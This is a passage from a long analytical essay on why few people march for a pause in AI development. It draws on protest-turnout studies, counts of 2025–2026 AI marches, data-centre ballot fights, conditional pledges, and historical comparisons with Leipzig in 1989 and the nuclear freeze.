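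Fear could have had the same effect. The students thought that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent response from the government. Someone who worried mainly about the police would have been relieved to hear that the crowd would be small. This explanation has little relevance to a march past AI company offices in San Francisco.

A third possibility is that people march partly to show who they are. Joining a march of a few thousand would mark a person as committed more clearly than joining one of half a million. Among students who had guessed too high, those who marched after learning the true figure had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did, and such friends would presumably have been impressed. Of 59 people the researchers surveyed who had joined the following year's march, 27 said that being politically active was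 an important part of their identity, and 28 thought the march would bring political change.

Some people who march for a pause may have similar motives. If all of a woman's friends worry about AI, she may earn more of their respect as one of 400 marchers than as one of 400,000. Someone whose friends have never mentioned AI may just find the smaller march embarrassing.

Cantoni and colleagues expect larger crowds to put people off mainly in long-running movements, and in places where the authorities tolerate small protests but might not tolerate huge ones. They expect the reverse in a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or fail. They also warn that the effect could change direction at a different level of turnout, even in Hong Kong.

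That last warning matters for AI because the marches have been so small. If marchers mainly want to stand out, news of growth should deter them most when the crowd is small. But the news might encourage people who mainly want the movement to be taken seriously. If that takes several thousand marchers, a march that grows from 400 to 1,000 still needs more people, and its growth might make it seem more worth joining. Nobody knows which motive is more common among people who might march for a pause.

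### Two sides of the same street in Germany

In Germany, the same sort of news had opposite effects on two groups of protesters. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2022) studied two demonstrations by the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), in Berlin in May 2018 and Erfurt a year later, and the left-wing counterprotests. They recruited 567 people on the right and 897 on the left who lived near the two cities through Facebook advertisements.

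The researchers had collected high and low forecasts of turnout from people familiar with the organisers. In Berlin the forecasts were 10,000 and 5,000, and in Erfurt 3,000 and 1,000. Each respondent saw one forecast for their own side and one for the other side, chosen at random, and then said how likely they were to take part.

People on the right were 0.15 standard deviations less willing to protest when the forecast for their own side was high rather than low, while people on the left were 0.17 standard deviations more willing. When the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no, the changes were about six percentage points in each direction. The size of the opposing protest did not significantly affect either side's willingness.

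Most of this evidence concerns intentions, which far exceeded attendance in Hong Kong. In Germany, researchers tried to measure attendance by asking people for photographs from the protests, but few sent one from Berlin and nobody did from Erfurt. The effects on photographs in Berlin were in the same directions as the effects on intentions, but were only marginally significant on the left and not significant on the right.

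Hager and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between the two sides. The left-wing supporters knew more people who had protested before. They were also more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs had organised a procession with electronic music and Erfurt's counterprotest included a free pop concert, while the AfD offered speeches. Finally, the left-wing protesters could expect more public approval. In a representative survey, 54% of Germans said they would scorn people who had joined the AfD protest in Berlin, while 24% said this of the counterprotesters.

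All three explanations are plausible, but the researchers hadn't registered them in advance, and comparing two movements that differ in so many ways can't show which difference mattered. If the explanations are right, a march for a pause shares at least one advantage with the German left, because most of the public leans towards its side on AI. It's doubtful whether it has the other two. People who follow AI risk online may know nobody who has been to a protest, and a march whose demand is a conditional promise from chief executives doesn't sound much like a party, though organisers could change that with live music.

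Among AfD supporters, the high forecast reduced willingness to protest by 0.4 standard deviations in people who had never protested and by only 0.08 in those who had. If that holds for other movements, a high forecast could discourage many of the people AI campaigners still need to recruit, since most of them have presumably never protested. We can't tell from the German respondents whether it does, because they had already been to about five protests on average, according to Hager and colleagues' online appendix.

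### Friends and strangers

Several of the Hong Kong researchers later found that people's friends affect whether they keep protesting. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) gave randomly chosen university students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. They also varied how many students in the same year and subject received it. Attending once made students more likely to attend later protests, but only when enough of their social circle had received the incentive too.

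This need not contradict the earlier Hong Kong result, in which expecting more classmates to march made students stay away, because the two experiments changed different things. In 2016 the students learned a figure about everyone in the survey, most of whom they would never have met. They probably already knew whether their close friends were going, so they learned nothing about that from the figure. The later experiment gave groups of acquaintances a reason to go to the same protest, whatever they believed about anyone else. A student could stay home because she expects many strangers to march, and later keep going to protests because her friends do.

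In research on student protests in Chile, classmates' participation made a student more likely to take part. Cantoni and colleagues point out that a student whose friends are going may learn from them where to meet, become convinced that the cause is good, or expect a bigger crowd. Such studies measure these influences together, so they don't contradict the finding that expecting a bigger crowd can put people off.

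Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers on both Hong Kong experiments, said in an article for the American Economic Association that the way to produce people who stay committed to a movement is "through social groups". This agrees with Chwe's argument about close friends, although the experiment didn't measure what friends knew about each other. Yuchtman's view suggests that ten newcomers from one university department would be more likely to return to the next AI march than ten strangers who had each read about the first one online.

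### When news about others should bring people out

Consider again the supporter who values taking part in a successful march at $400 and whose costs are $100. She goes if she thinks its chance of success, p, is above 25%. Now suppose she has a brother with the same costs who marches out of duty. Standing by the cause when it is struggling is worth $150 to him, but he gets nothing from a march that succeeds, since it would have managed without him. Their conditions for going are

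400p > 100 for her, and 150(1 − p) > 100 for him.

She will go if p is above a quarter, and he will go if it is below a third. If news of a larger crowd raises p from 10% to 40%, she decides to go and he decides to stay at home. If it raises p only to 30%, they both go. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same news can have opposite effects within one family. They also suggest that turnout may be highest when people hear that success is possible but far from certain.

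Learning that others agree affects people differently from learning that others will march. It makes speaking up less embarrassing, as it apparently did for the Saudi husbands, and should encourage people to speak up however they feel about crowds. It affects whether they march mainly by changing how many others they expect to march, and people who remember the 400 marchers in San Francisco may still expect a low turnout.

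So publicising polls on AI should do more to encourage conversations and public statements, and to shift politicians' positions, than to increase turnout at marches. It might even reduce turnout, because someone who felt obliged to march when she thought she was almost alone may feel less obliged once she learns that most people agree with her.

Telling people how few have marched could backfire too, but the Hong Kong result makes it more promising than it sounds. If sympathisers on AI overestimate how many people are active, as happens with climate change, an accurate figure might bring out those who had assumed that enough others were already acting, though it might also discourage those who want company. Campaigners could say both that most people agree and that hardly any have marched, which would reassure sympathisers that their views are common and show them that they are needed. This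 is a reasonable guess, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it.

Neither the Hong Kong nor the German researchers tested common knowledge. Each person read a figure alone in an online survey, without learning whether anyone else had seen it, so the information was more like the messenger's private message than the loudspeaker's public announcement. People who want to march with others are the most likely to respond to a public announcement, and a private message gives them less reason to expect that others will march. A public announcement could therefore raise turnout even where a private message lowers it. In that case, experiments with private messages would make publicity look less useful than it is.

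An organiser with a large mailing list could test much of this at the next march. She would first ask everyone on the list to guess how many Americans want a pause and how many people on the list will attend. She would then tell one random group a poll result, another how many people have registered, and a third only the time and place, and count who comes from each group by checking names at the start of the march. Social Change Lab's trial could not test this because it varied the harms people read about rather than what they knew about each other.

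If 3% of the list would march anyway, she would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. She would need about twice as many if people who guessed too low and people who guessed too high react in opposite ways, because she would have to analyse them separately. Testing a public announcement would be even harder, because everyone nearby would hear it and she would have to randomize whole campuses or cities instead of individual people.

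## The record of protests, walkouts and pledges on AI

Protests about AI are growing, but from a very small base. Two people attended the first protest by PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Transformer reports that a few dozen joined a PauseAI protest in the summer of 2025. About 300 marched through London in February 2026, when the group joined with Pull the Plug, a newer campaign more concerned with the harm AI already does. In November several hundred people, perhaps a thousand, marched to Downing Street.

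Counts of the same march often differ. Transformer estimated that the February march peaked at 300 people and reported Pull the Plug's figure of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026) claimed more than 300, while a volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) said she had marched with thousands. For the San Francisco march on 11 July, Hindustan Times reported over 200 people, RF-News' *San Francisco* about 350 and Financial Express (2026) about 400. For the London march on 21 November, News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds", while the Russian state news agency TASS counted about 1,000, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

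| Date | Place | Demand | Turnout | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter | Six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Over 30,000 signatures | Organisers |
| September 2025 | London | Freeze AI development | At least one hunger striker | Press |
| 28 February 2026 | London | Heads of AI companies to back a pause | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Press, organisers |
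| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Each company to pause if the others do | Nearly 200 | Organiser |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | The same | Over 200 to about 400 | Press |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI race | About two dozen | Local broadcaster |
| 20 October 2026 | More than 50 US cities | Freeze AI development until the public has a say | No national count | |
| November 2026 | Seven US cities | Keep AI out of schools | No count | |
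| 21 November 2026 | London | Pause and tighter regulation | Hundreds to about 1,000 | Press |

Far more people signed the 2023 letter than joined any march, as one would expect when signing takes a minute. The hunger striker was Michael Trazzi, a former AI researcher who later organised both San Francisco marches in the table through his group Stop the AI Race. Pull the Plug has called another London march for 5 December (*Sign Up to March Against The Machines*).

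### How many sympathisers march

About 267 million adults live in the United States, so the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly represent roughly 171 million people, or 430,000 for each San Francisco marcher. Most of them live too far away to have gone, so the next table counts only people nearby, returning to the example region of five million adults with a march of 400.

| Who counts as a sympathiser | Share of adults | People in the region | Sympathisers per marcher |
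|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 3.2 million | 8,000 |
| Would rather pause AI than continue | 48% | 2.4 million | 6,000 |
| Prefers a temporary ban to guardrails | 21% | 1.05 million | 2,600 |

If only 200 people came, the numbers in the last column double. Turnout in London was no better. In the Opinium poll, 55% of British adults wanted to pause or stop the most powerful AI. If that share held in London, it would be almost four million of the city's roughly seven million adults. Even by the TASS count, about one in 3,900 of them marched in November.

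The No Kings protests against President Trump on 18 October 2025 show how many people will turn out for some causes. Hindustan Times' *How many people participated in the No Kings protests?* reports that the organisers counted about seven million people at 2,600 to 2,700 events. Organisers have a reason to exaggerate, but Peoples Dispatch's *7 million took to the streets across United States for “No Kings”* (2025) reports that the New York police counted more than 100,000 in that city. If the seven million figure is right, one American adult in 38 took part. The rate among people who agreed with the protesters must have been higher, since many Americans supported Trump.

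Peoples Dispatch also reports that 50,000 people marched in San Francisco that day, 125 times as many as came to the AI march there in July. People in the region will therefore go to a protest in the city if they care about the cause and expect a large crowd. Besides its cause, No Kings had the advantage of holding events near most Americans' homes. The organisers' previous protest in June had also drawn about 4.8 million people by their own count, so people had little reason to worry about marching alone.

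A conversion rate doesn't show why people stayed at home. If only one in 100 of the region's 3.2 million sympathisers heard about the July march beforehand, then 32,000 people knew about it and one in 80 of them went, which is a respectable rate. If half of the sympathisers heard about it, only one in 4,000 of those went. The organisers need more publicity in the first case, and need to give people a better reason to come in the second. A survey asking local people whether they had known about the march would help to distinguish the two cases, but none seems to exist.

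Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in the days around Coxon's post. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a repost of a British press report, says that new volunteers for PauseAI's international network rose from about 100 a week after the Hugging Face attack to 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The campaign could contact these people. Yet even if only 20,000 signed up in Britain and all of the thousand marchers in November came from that list, 95% of the list did not march. Many of them must live far from London, but a lack of invitations is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

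*One year of PauseAI UK* describes a scenario in which the group's protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster. Starting from 300 people in February, attendance would reach about 730 in November, which fits the reports, but it would not reach a million until about the end of 2032. A commenter compared this growth with a forecast that AI will match top human experts by February 2029, when the largest march would have only about 10,600 people. But too few protests have taken place to tell whether attendance is doubling at a steady rate, and a single serious accident could change that rate.

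### The October walkout

On 20 October 2026 people protested in more than 50 American cities, according to UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*, citing France 24. This was the first AI protest on a national scale, and most of the groups behind it already existed for other purposes. The organisers' page, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists 18 partners, including the climate group Sunrise Movement, the Women's March, the consumer group Public Citizen and the trade union National Nurses United. The page also displays warnings from Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei and Altman, so the organisers were using AI insiders' statements from September to recruit people for a protest against the insiders' companies.

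No national turnout figure seems to exist. If 50 cities averaged 100 protesters each, the total was 5,000. If they averaged about 2,600, as No Kings events did, it was 130,000. The number of cities is therefore good evidence of how many organisers took part but weak evidence of total turnout.

The organisers wanted a pause until the public has more say over AI, a share in its economic benefits and stronger protection, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*. Local protesters often wanted something more specific. The Florida students were mainly worried about surveillance. Denver7 reported that a student organiser in Colorado was concerned about the environment and cheating in exams. Protesters in Denver gathered outside the state's utilities regulator to demand a moratorium on data centres. Boston 25 News (2026) quoted a student who thought AI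 "should be more regulated", and the president of the state teachers' union, who wanted "schools, not screens".

Some of these people may want regulation more than a freeze, like the voters who preferred guardrails to a ban. The walkout is therefore better evidence of general opposition to the AI industry than of support for a pause. It also shows that organisers can attract people without persuading all of them that AI might cause human extinction, the argument that did worst in Social Change Lab's trial.

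Some people who fear extinction from AI are uneasy about marching with people who have other concerns about it. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is a first-time protester's account of the February march in London. The protester, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, left with mixed feelings and called some of the other concerns, such as AI's water use, "dumb". Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, says in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that most people in AI safety favour broad coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they see who their partners would be. For the February march, he kept a separate sign-up page and separate demands. *You should come to the AI protest*, a supporter's appeal, tells readers to expect people who care about water or never use AI, and argues that change needs such a coalition.

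At the November march in London, a 33-year-old called Chris told the Turkish agency Anadolu that his fears sounded "very crazy and very science fiction", according to Yeni Şafak. He and a fellow marcher, Josh, gave only their first names. This is weak evidence that people who want a pause soften what they say to avoid looking like cranks, because people withhold their surnames from reporters for many reasons, and Chris marched anyway.

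### Are the protests small and manufactured?

Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, dismissed a September march past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI and Anthropic as the work of "a small but vocal contingent". "Small" is fair, since Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters outside a software conference on 17 September, only nine days after Coxon's post. If people had been waiting for a conspicuous event to show them that others agreed, one might have expected a larger turnout, although the rally was on a Thursday morning.

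Miller's reply to such criticism is that the movement is young. "What seemed like a tiny protest eight months ago was leading to this," he told Transformer in February, adding that this one would also look tiny beside what came next. Small protests can also reach people who weren't there. Formosa Deportiva reports that an activist from Pull the Plug interrupted an AI conference in London with a speech that got 153,000 likes on Instagram. Another member, a bartender called Emma, helped disrupt a dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking. She said she wanted to show people that they "don't have to feel powerless", so she seems to think that feeling powerless stops others from protesting.

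The charge that the protests are manufactured has some basis, because people in the AI industry pay for part of the movement. According to the organisers, an anonymous funder who works in AI backs Pull the Plug, which has about 300 members. In *Stop AI march*, a friendly account of the July march in San Francisco, Sloan wondered who had paid for the marching band. None of these accounts suggests that anyone paid people to march. In Olson's theory, someone who values a shared benefit enough may pay for it even if nobody else contributes, so a rich donor who fears extinction might well cover a campaign's costs. But as long as the funder is anonymous, outsiders can't check whether they would profit from restrictions on a rival company.

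Big protests face the same accusation. Before the No Kings march, Attorney General Pam Bondi pointed to "thousands of signs that all match" and said someone was funding it, according to Peoples Dispatch. A protest with professional signs has money behind it, but the signs don't show whether the people holding them believe the message.

### Data centres and classrooms

Campaigners have won more against data centres than against the development of more capable AI. One win was Governor Hochul's one-year pause in New York. In November 2026, voters also approved most of the local ballot measures to restrict data centres, including 21 in Ohio, according to the libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Some of the approved measures only changed planning rules or required approval for new sites, while others were outright bans or moratoriums.

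People can see a data centre from the road, worry about its effect on their electricity bills, and complain to a council whose members live nearby. Residents' associations and environmental groups may already exist to organise them. By contrast, someone who wants to stop the training of a more powerful model doesn't know where or when it is happening, and the people who could stop it run a company or a national government.

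The difference also matters for free riding. Suppose a data centre would cost a household $10,000 in higher bills and a lower house price, and one vote has a one-in-1,000 chance of deciding a small town's ballot. Voting against the data centre then has an expected value of $10 to a selfish resident. For the marcher, with the same $10,000 at stake but a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, the expected value would be one cent.

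The success of these campaigns fits the view that people act when they think they can win. But it doesn't show that a winnable target would mobilise people who want a pause, because opponents of a data centre may have no objection to AI. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes the backlash more to electric bills than to abstract fears. Local victories also may not slow AI down. Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, and that Elon Musk has revived the idea of putting data centres in space.

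Parents have also had some success with schools. About a week after the midterm elections, they rallied outside Google's New York headquarters and in six other cities, according to Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026). By then New York City had already enacted a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many younger pupils, Los Angeles had limited its use on school devices, and Google had said it would turn off its AI tools for schools unless administrators turned them on. The rallies came too late to have caused these changes, though earlier campaigning may have helped. One of the protesters, Kelly Clancy, belongs to a coalition that wants a two-year pause on generative AI in New York City's schools, which would not require agreement from China or other cities.

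### The midterm elections

Two political groups with opposing views on AI regulation spent heavily in the 2026 midterms. Public First, which shares its name with Politico's polling firm, favours stricter regulation and has funding from Amodei. It spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future wants lighter regulation and has the support of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026).

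On these figures, Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%, but the comparison is misleading because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its main success was in June, when Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary. Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him, and Public First had spent $15 million supporting him. Months earlier, Weigel (2025) had reported in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that the group's attacks were helping Bores. In the general election, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in strongly Republican South Carolina.

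Democrats did well almost everywhere, which makes it hard to say how much AI contributed. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) says that Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio drew on unease about data centres to defeat Republican incumbents. But Democrats who didn't mention data centres also gained from the swing to their party. Better evidence would come from comparing similar districts where candidates did and didn't campaign on AI.

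*So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that 56% of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But HR NEWS says voters don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. Both can be true, because voters who call AI a major factor might say the same about prices, health care and immigration. The exit polls also combined AI with data centres, so they can't show how many people were thinking of advanced AI.

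The donors' behaviour may be more informative. According to HR NEWS, an analysis by The Intercept found that the two groups' networks put $50.7 million into the primaries but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. The Intercept concluded that the industry had pulled back once the public's views became clear. If so, public opinion influenced wealthy donors even though few voters had marched.

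If people are falsifying their preferences, opposition should appear in secret ballots before it appears in street protests, and the local ballot measures fit that pattern. But voters had already told pollsters openly that they disliked AI and data centres, so they probably didn't need a secret ballot to express their opposition. Voting is also much easier than marching, and people rarely feel embarrassed to vote when few others turn out. Calls to legislators would be a useful intermediate case, since calling is almost as easy as voting but reveals the caller's view to an official. However, legislators' offices rarely publish how many calls they receive.

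### Promises that depend on other promises

A conditional pledge is a promise to act that binds only if enough others make it too. Stop the AI Race wants each AI company to pledge to pause if every other major lab "credibly does the same", as quoted in Financial Express. The group also wants an international agreement that includes China, according to Hindustan Times. During the pause, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers would work on safety and narrower kinds of AI instead of training larger models.

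A company that makes such a promise doesn't have to stop alone. In the earlier example of two companies, each got 3 points from a joint slowdown, 1 from a race and 0 from slowing down alone. A company that promises to pause only if its rival does can't end up with 0 as long as the rival keeps its word. If the rival refuses to promise, both keep racing and the first company has lost nothing.

This also makes the promise easy to give insincerely. A chief executive who is sure that at least one competitor will refuse can sign without expecting ever to pause. The group's website cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when a Bloomberg journalist asked him in January about a collective pause. That is encouraging, but he didn't have to say which companies would need to join or how he would know that they had stopped. It is also hard to get every major lab to take part.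 If there were seven labs and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all seven would agree would be below 50%.

Even if they all signed, a company might secretly carry on. In the version of the example where racing alone was worth 4 points, cheating beats the 3 points from a joint slowdown. Now suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a cheat before it gains anything, after which everyone goes back to racing. Cheating is then worth

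4(1 − d) + 1 × d = 4 − 3d

which is less than 3 only if d is above one third. With no inspection, each company has a reason to break its promise and to assume that the others will do so too. If racing alone were worth only 2 points, no company would want to cheat, but inspection would still help because none of them can be certain that the others see it that way. This is why the word "credibly" matters so much in the demand.

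The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, asks people to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty banning superintelligence, but only if 100,000 people make the pledge. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the site, explains that large marches can be powerful but small ones "can send the wrong message". The organisers would normally give at least a month's notice. By 31 May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 had asked for updates.

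Raemon, who designed the pledge page, wrote in *Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March* that he hoped the number of pledges would snowball once it passed 1,000, because people would start to think the march might happen. The count was 711 when he wrote and slightly over 1,000 by the end of May. He argued that a march of 100,000 would show people who speak about extinction that they weren't lonely dissidents, whereas a march of 10,000 would take almost as much work and achieve far less.

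Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that the 2011 protests in Moscow grew after people saw that the first one was safe to attend. This reader thought a march of 10,000 in San Francisco would make a march of 100,000 in Washington more likely. Raemon replied that the Moscow protests had started with at least 50,000 people. Another reader said they would fly to Washington for a march of 100,000 but not for one of 10,000, which is a high threshold for joining.

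A pledge with a single target doesn't show how many people would join a march of a different size. Suppose 1,500 people would join a march of 1,000, 12,000 would join a march of 10,000, and 60,000 would join a march of 100,000. A pledge with a target of 100,000 would fail, even though a march of 12,000 was possible. The organisers could instead ask each person for the smallest march they would join, then hold the largest march for which enough people had signed up. This would measure what Granovetter calls each person's threshold before anyone had to act.

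People who sign a pledge may not keep it. The Free State Project asked libertarians to pledge to move to New Hampshire within five years of 20,000 people signing. It reached that number in February 2016, but by its own count only about 6,000 people had moved by 2022. Marching is much easier than moving house, so more people might keep a pledge to march, but only about 40% of the Dutch residents who intended to demonstrate in The Hague did so, and fewer than one in five of the Hong Kong students who planned to march did. At those rates, 100,000 pledges would produce about 18,000 to 40,000 marchers.

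That shortfall could keep people away. Someone who will go only if 100,000 others do should stay at home if she expects 60% of those who pledged to drop out, and others may reason the same way. At the Dutch rate, the organisers would need 250,000 pledges to get the crowd they promised. They could also take a deposit and return it to people who turn up, though fewer people would then sign. One of Raemon's readers found even the free pledge too demanding, because with a month's notice they could attend on fewer than half of all possible days.

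Conditional pledges are most useful to people who would march in a large crowd but fear being part of a small one. They also help those who think protest is futile only because they expect nobody else to come. They do less about free riding, since anyone who expects the target to be met without her can leave it to the others. Companies can't free ride in this way under Stop the AI Race's condition, because any major lab can prevent the pause by refusing. Pledges can also protect people who are hiding their views, provided the organisers keep the names secret until the target is reached. The Washington page does something like this by showing only the total.

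Pledges can't make people care. Only 1,056 people had signed a free pledge that guaranteed they wouldn't march alone, far fewer than one might expect if millions of Americans were waiting for others to join them. But the organisers had barely advertised it, and Raemon's appeal addressed readers of a website where many people already worry about AI. The page also ties the march to the belief that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, which put off some readers who otherwise favoured the ban. The count also dates from before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. A well-advertised pledge with a plainer demand and a choice of thresholds would be a much better test of how many people are waiting for others.

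## Comparisons with other issues

Until someone runs a better-designed pledge, the closest substitute is evidence of what happened on other issues where a majority agreed. One of the six majorities discussed here helped bring down a government, and another lost a vote over a single slaughterhouse.

### Leipzig in the autumn of 1989

In June 1953 half a million East Germans rose against their communist government. The government crushed the revolt, and there were no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. On 4 September 1989 around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, which held prayers for peace on Mondays, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party). Nine weeks later more than 300,000 people marched in the city, which had a population of about 530,000. *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann, 1997) dates this peak to 6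 November, three days before the Berlin Wall fell.

| Monday | Reported turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September | About 1,200 |
| 2 October | 8,000 to 25,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000, or 124,500 to 166,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 200,000 to 320,000 |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 |

Some of the crowd figures that make the 1989 Leipzig demonstrations look like a textbook cascade are guesses. Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, traced the figure of 70,000 for 9 October to four activists in a church office whom journalists kept telephoning. One suggested 50,000, another 90,000, and they settled on a number in between. An activist recalled that their contact in Berlin always told them there must be more people than the Monday before, so they would say 90,000 or so the next time. Some of the steady growth in the reported figures may therefore reflect what the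 press expected.

Opp and a colleague later measured the area the crowd had filled at 41,500 square metres. Photographs suggested three or four people per square metre, which gives the higher range in the table. This assumes that the crowd was equally dense everywhere, but a survey in 1990 also suggested a larger crowd. Of 1,225 Leipzigers who answered, 26% said they had marched that evening. They sealed their written answers in envelopes, so they had little reason to boast to the interviewer. The most important march was probably about twice as large as most histories say, and nobody knows how much larger the following week's march was.

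People in Leipzig had good reason to stay at home on 9 October 1989. Three days earlier the local paper had printed a militia commander's threat of violence, and about 8,000 armed men were waiting. According to Hertle, in *Zur Leipziger Montagsdemonstration vom 9. Oktober 1989*, the crowd was so unexpectedly large that these men lost the will to stop it. They had no orders from Berlin to intervene, and they withdrew. *9 October in Leipzig* describes how West German television spread the news around the country. The opposition paper telegraph (1989) reported that on 23 October the police were absent, and that members of an opposition group and passers-by formed a chain to protect the secret police building from the crowd.

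*Now out of Never* explains the revolution as a release of opposition that people had long concealed. The country's first free election, in March 1990, gives some idea of how large the hidden majority was. The former ruling party won only 16% of the vote, although some voters may have turned against it only after it fell.

The Leipzig marchers needed no membership lists or invitations, because anyone who wanted to protest knew to go to the square near the church on Monday after prayers ended at six. *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann 1994) credits Opp and his co-authors, in a footnote, with calling this a perfect example of a focal point, meaning a time and place that people choose because they expect others to choose it. AI protesters have no regular time and place like this.

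### What a crowd tells people

Lohmann explains Leipzig differently from Kuran. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and concluded that the protests revealed hidden information about how bad the government was. In her account, the government could not survive once everyone had this information.

A hypothetical city shows how a crowd can carry such information. In this city, 10,000 committed opponents of the government march whatever happens, and 100,000 moderates march only if their own dealings with the government have been bad. If the government is tolerable, 20% of the moderates have had bad dealings with it and the crowd is 30,000. If it is rotten, 70% have and the crowd is 80,000. Onlookers can therefore judge the government by the size of the crowd. They learn nothing from the committed opponents, who would have marched anyway. If they had expected 80,000 people,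 even a crowd as large as 30,000 would reassure them about the government.

In Kuran's theory, people mainly learn that others share a dislike they already feel. In Lohmann's, they learn that the government is worse than they had thought, so a march changes private opinions as well as public ones. She argues that the Monday marches later declined because they revealed less and less. But by then the marchers had also won open borders and free elections, and people tend to stop marching for things they already have. To choose between the two theories, we would need to know what East Germans privately thought before and after each march.

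If Lohmann is right, the nurses and teachers who supported October's walkout tell the public more than another 400 committed campaigners would. But an ordinary marcher knows little about the dangers of AI that a newspaper reader doesn't, whereas every East German knew how the state had treated her. The people with private knowledge of AI are the companies' employees. The warnings of September 2026 were closer than any AI protest has been to the Leipzig marches in revealing private knowledge, but the share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same afterwards as in February.

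Leipzig also raises the question of why so few people left the marching to others. Opp, with Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, argued that protesters overestimated their own influence. Lohmann replied that people can have a selfish reason to join without making any such mistake. In her example, a revolt needs three people out of ten, and success is worth 1 to each of the ten whether or not they join. Each person has a private cost of joining, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and joins if it is below a cut-off C. The cut-off must satisfy

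36C²(1 − C)⁷ = C

The left-hand side is the chance that exactly two of the other nine join, in which case one more person decides the outcome. The equation has three solutions. When C is 0, nobody joins. When C is about 0.036, the revolt succeeds less than 1% of the time, and when C is about 0.28, it succeeds about 57% of the time. The people and their costs are the same in all three cases, and only their expectations of each other differ.

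Lohmann conceded that crowds of thousands or more are hard to explain this way, because one person is so unlikely to change the outcome. In a reply, Opp argued that surveys reveal more about protesters' attitudes than her formal model does. But the surveys took place in 1990, after the protesters had won, and they might have remembered feeling less influential if they had lost.

### The American nuclear freeze

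In 1980 the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, under an agreement each could verify. Polls in 1982 usually found about 70% of Americans in favour, and supporters said so openly. Fear of nuclear war was widespread, and churches, doctors' groups and town meetings helped the campaign. In March 1982, about 160 town meetings in Vermont alone endorsed the freeze.

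On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between half a million and a million people marched in New York. Even the lower figure is about one marcher for every 240 American adults who supported a nuclear freeze. The San Francisco AI march in July had one marcher for every 2,600 to 8,000 sympathisers, even counting only those who lived nearby.

The freeze then did well in secret ballots. It won in nine of the ten states that voted on it in 1982, though with only about 52% in California. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that autumn, and neither superpower froze its arsenal. Ronald Reagan opposed the freeze and won 49 states in 1984 against Walter Mondale, who supported it.

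In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. Some historians think the movement helped push Reagan into negotiating, while others give most of the credit to Gorbachev. The campaigners did not get what they asked for but may have contributed to the treaty, so it is difficult to classify their campaign as a success or a failure.

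Stop the AI Race's demand is similar to Forsberg's nuclear freeze, since both ask rivals to stop together and to prove it. The freeze is a strong counterexample to the claim that conditional demands keep crowds small. It depended on the agreement of a hostile superpower and still produced one of the largest demonstrations in American history. People could also understand its name without knowing its conditions.

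Americans' support for the nuclear freeze fell well below half when pollsters asked them to suppose that the Soviet Union could cheat without being caught. Support for a pause in AI might have the same weakness, but polls haven't asked about a pause that China breaks in secret. Asking about that would show how much of the support depends on inspection.

### Background checks for gun buyers

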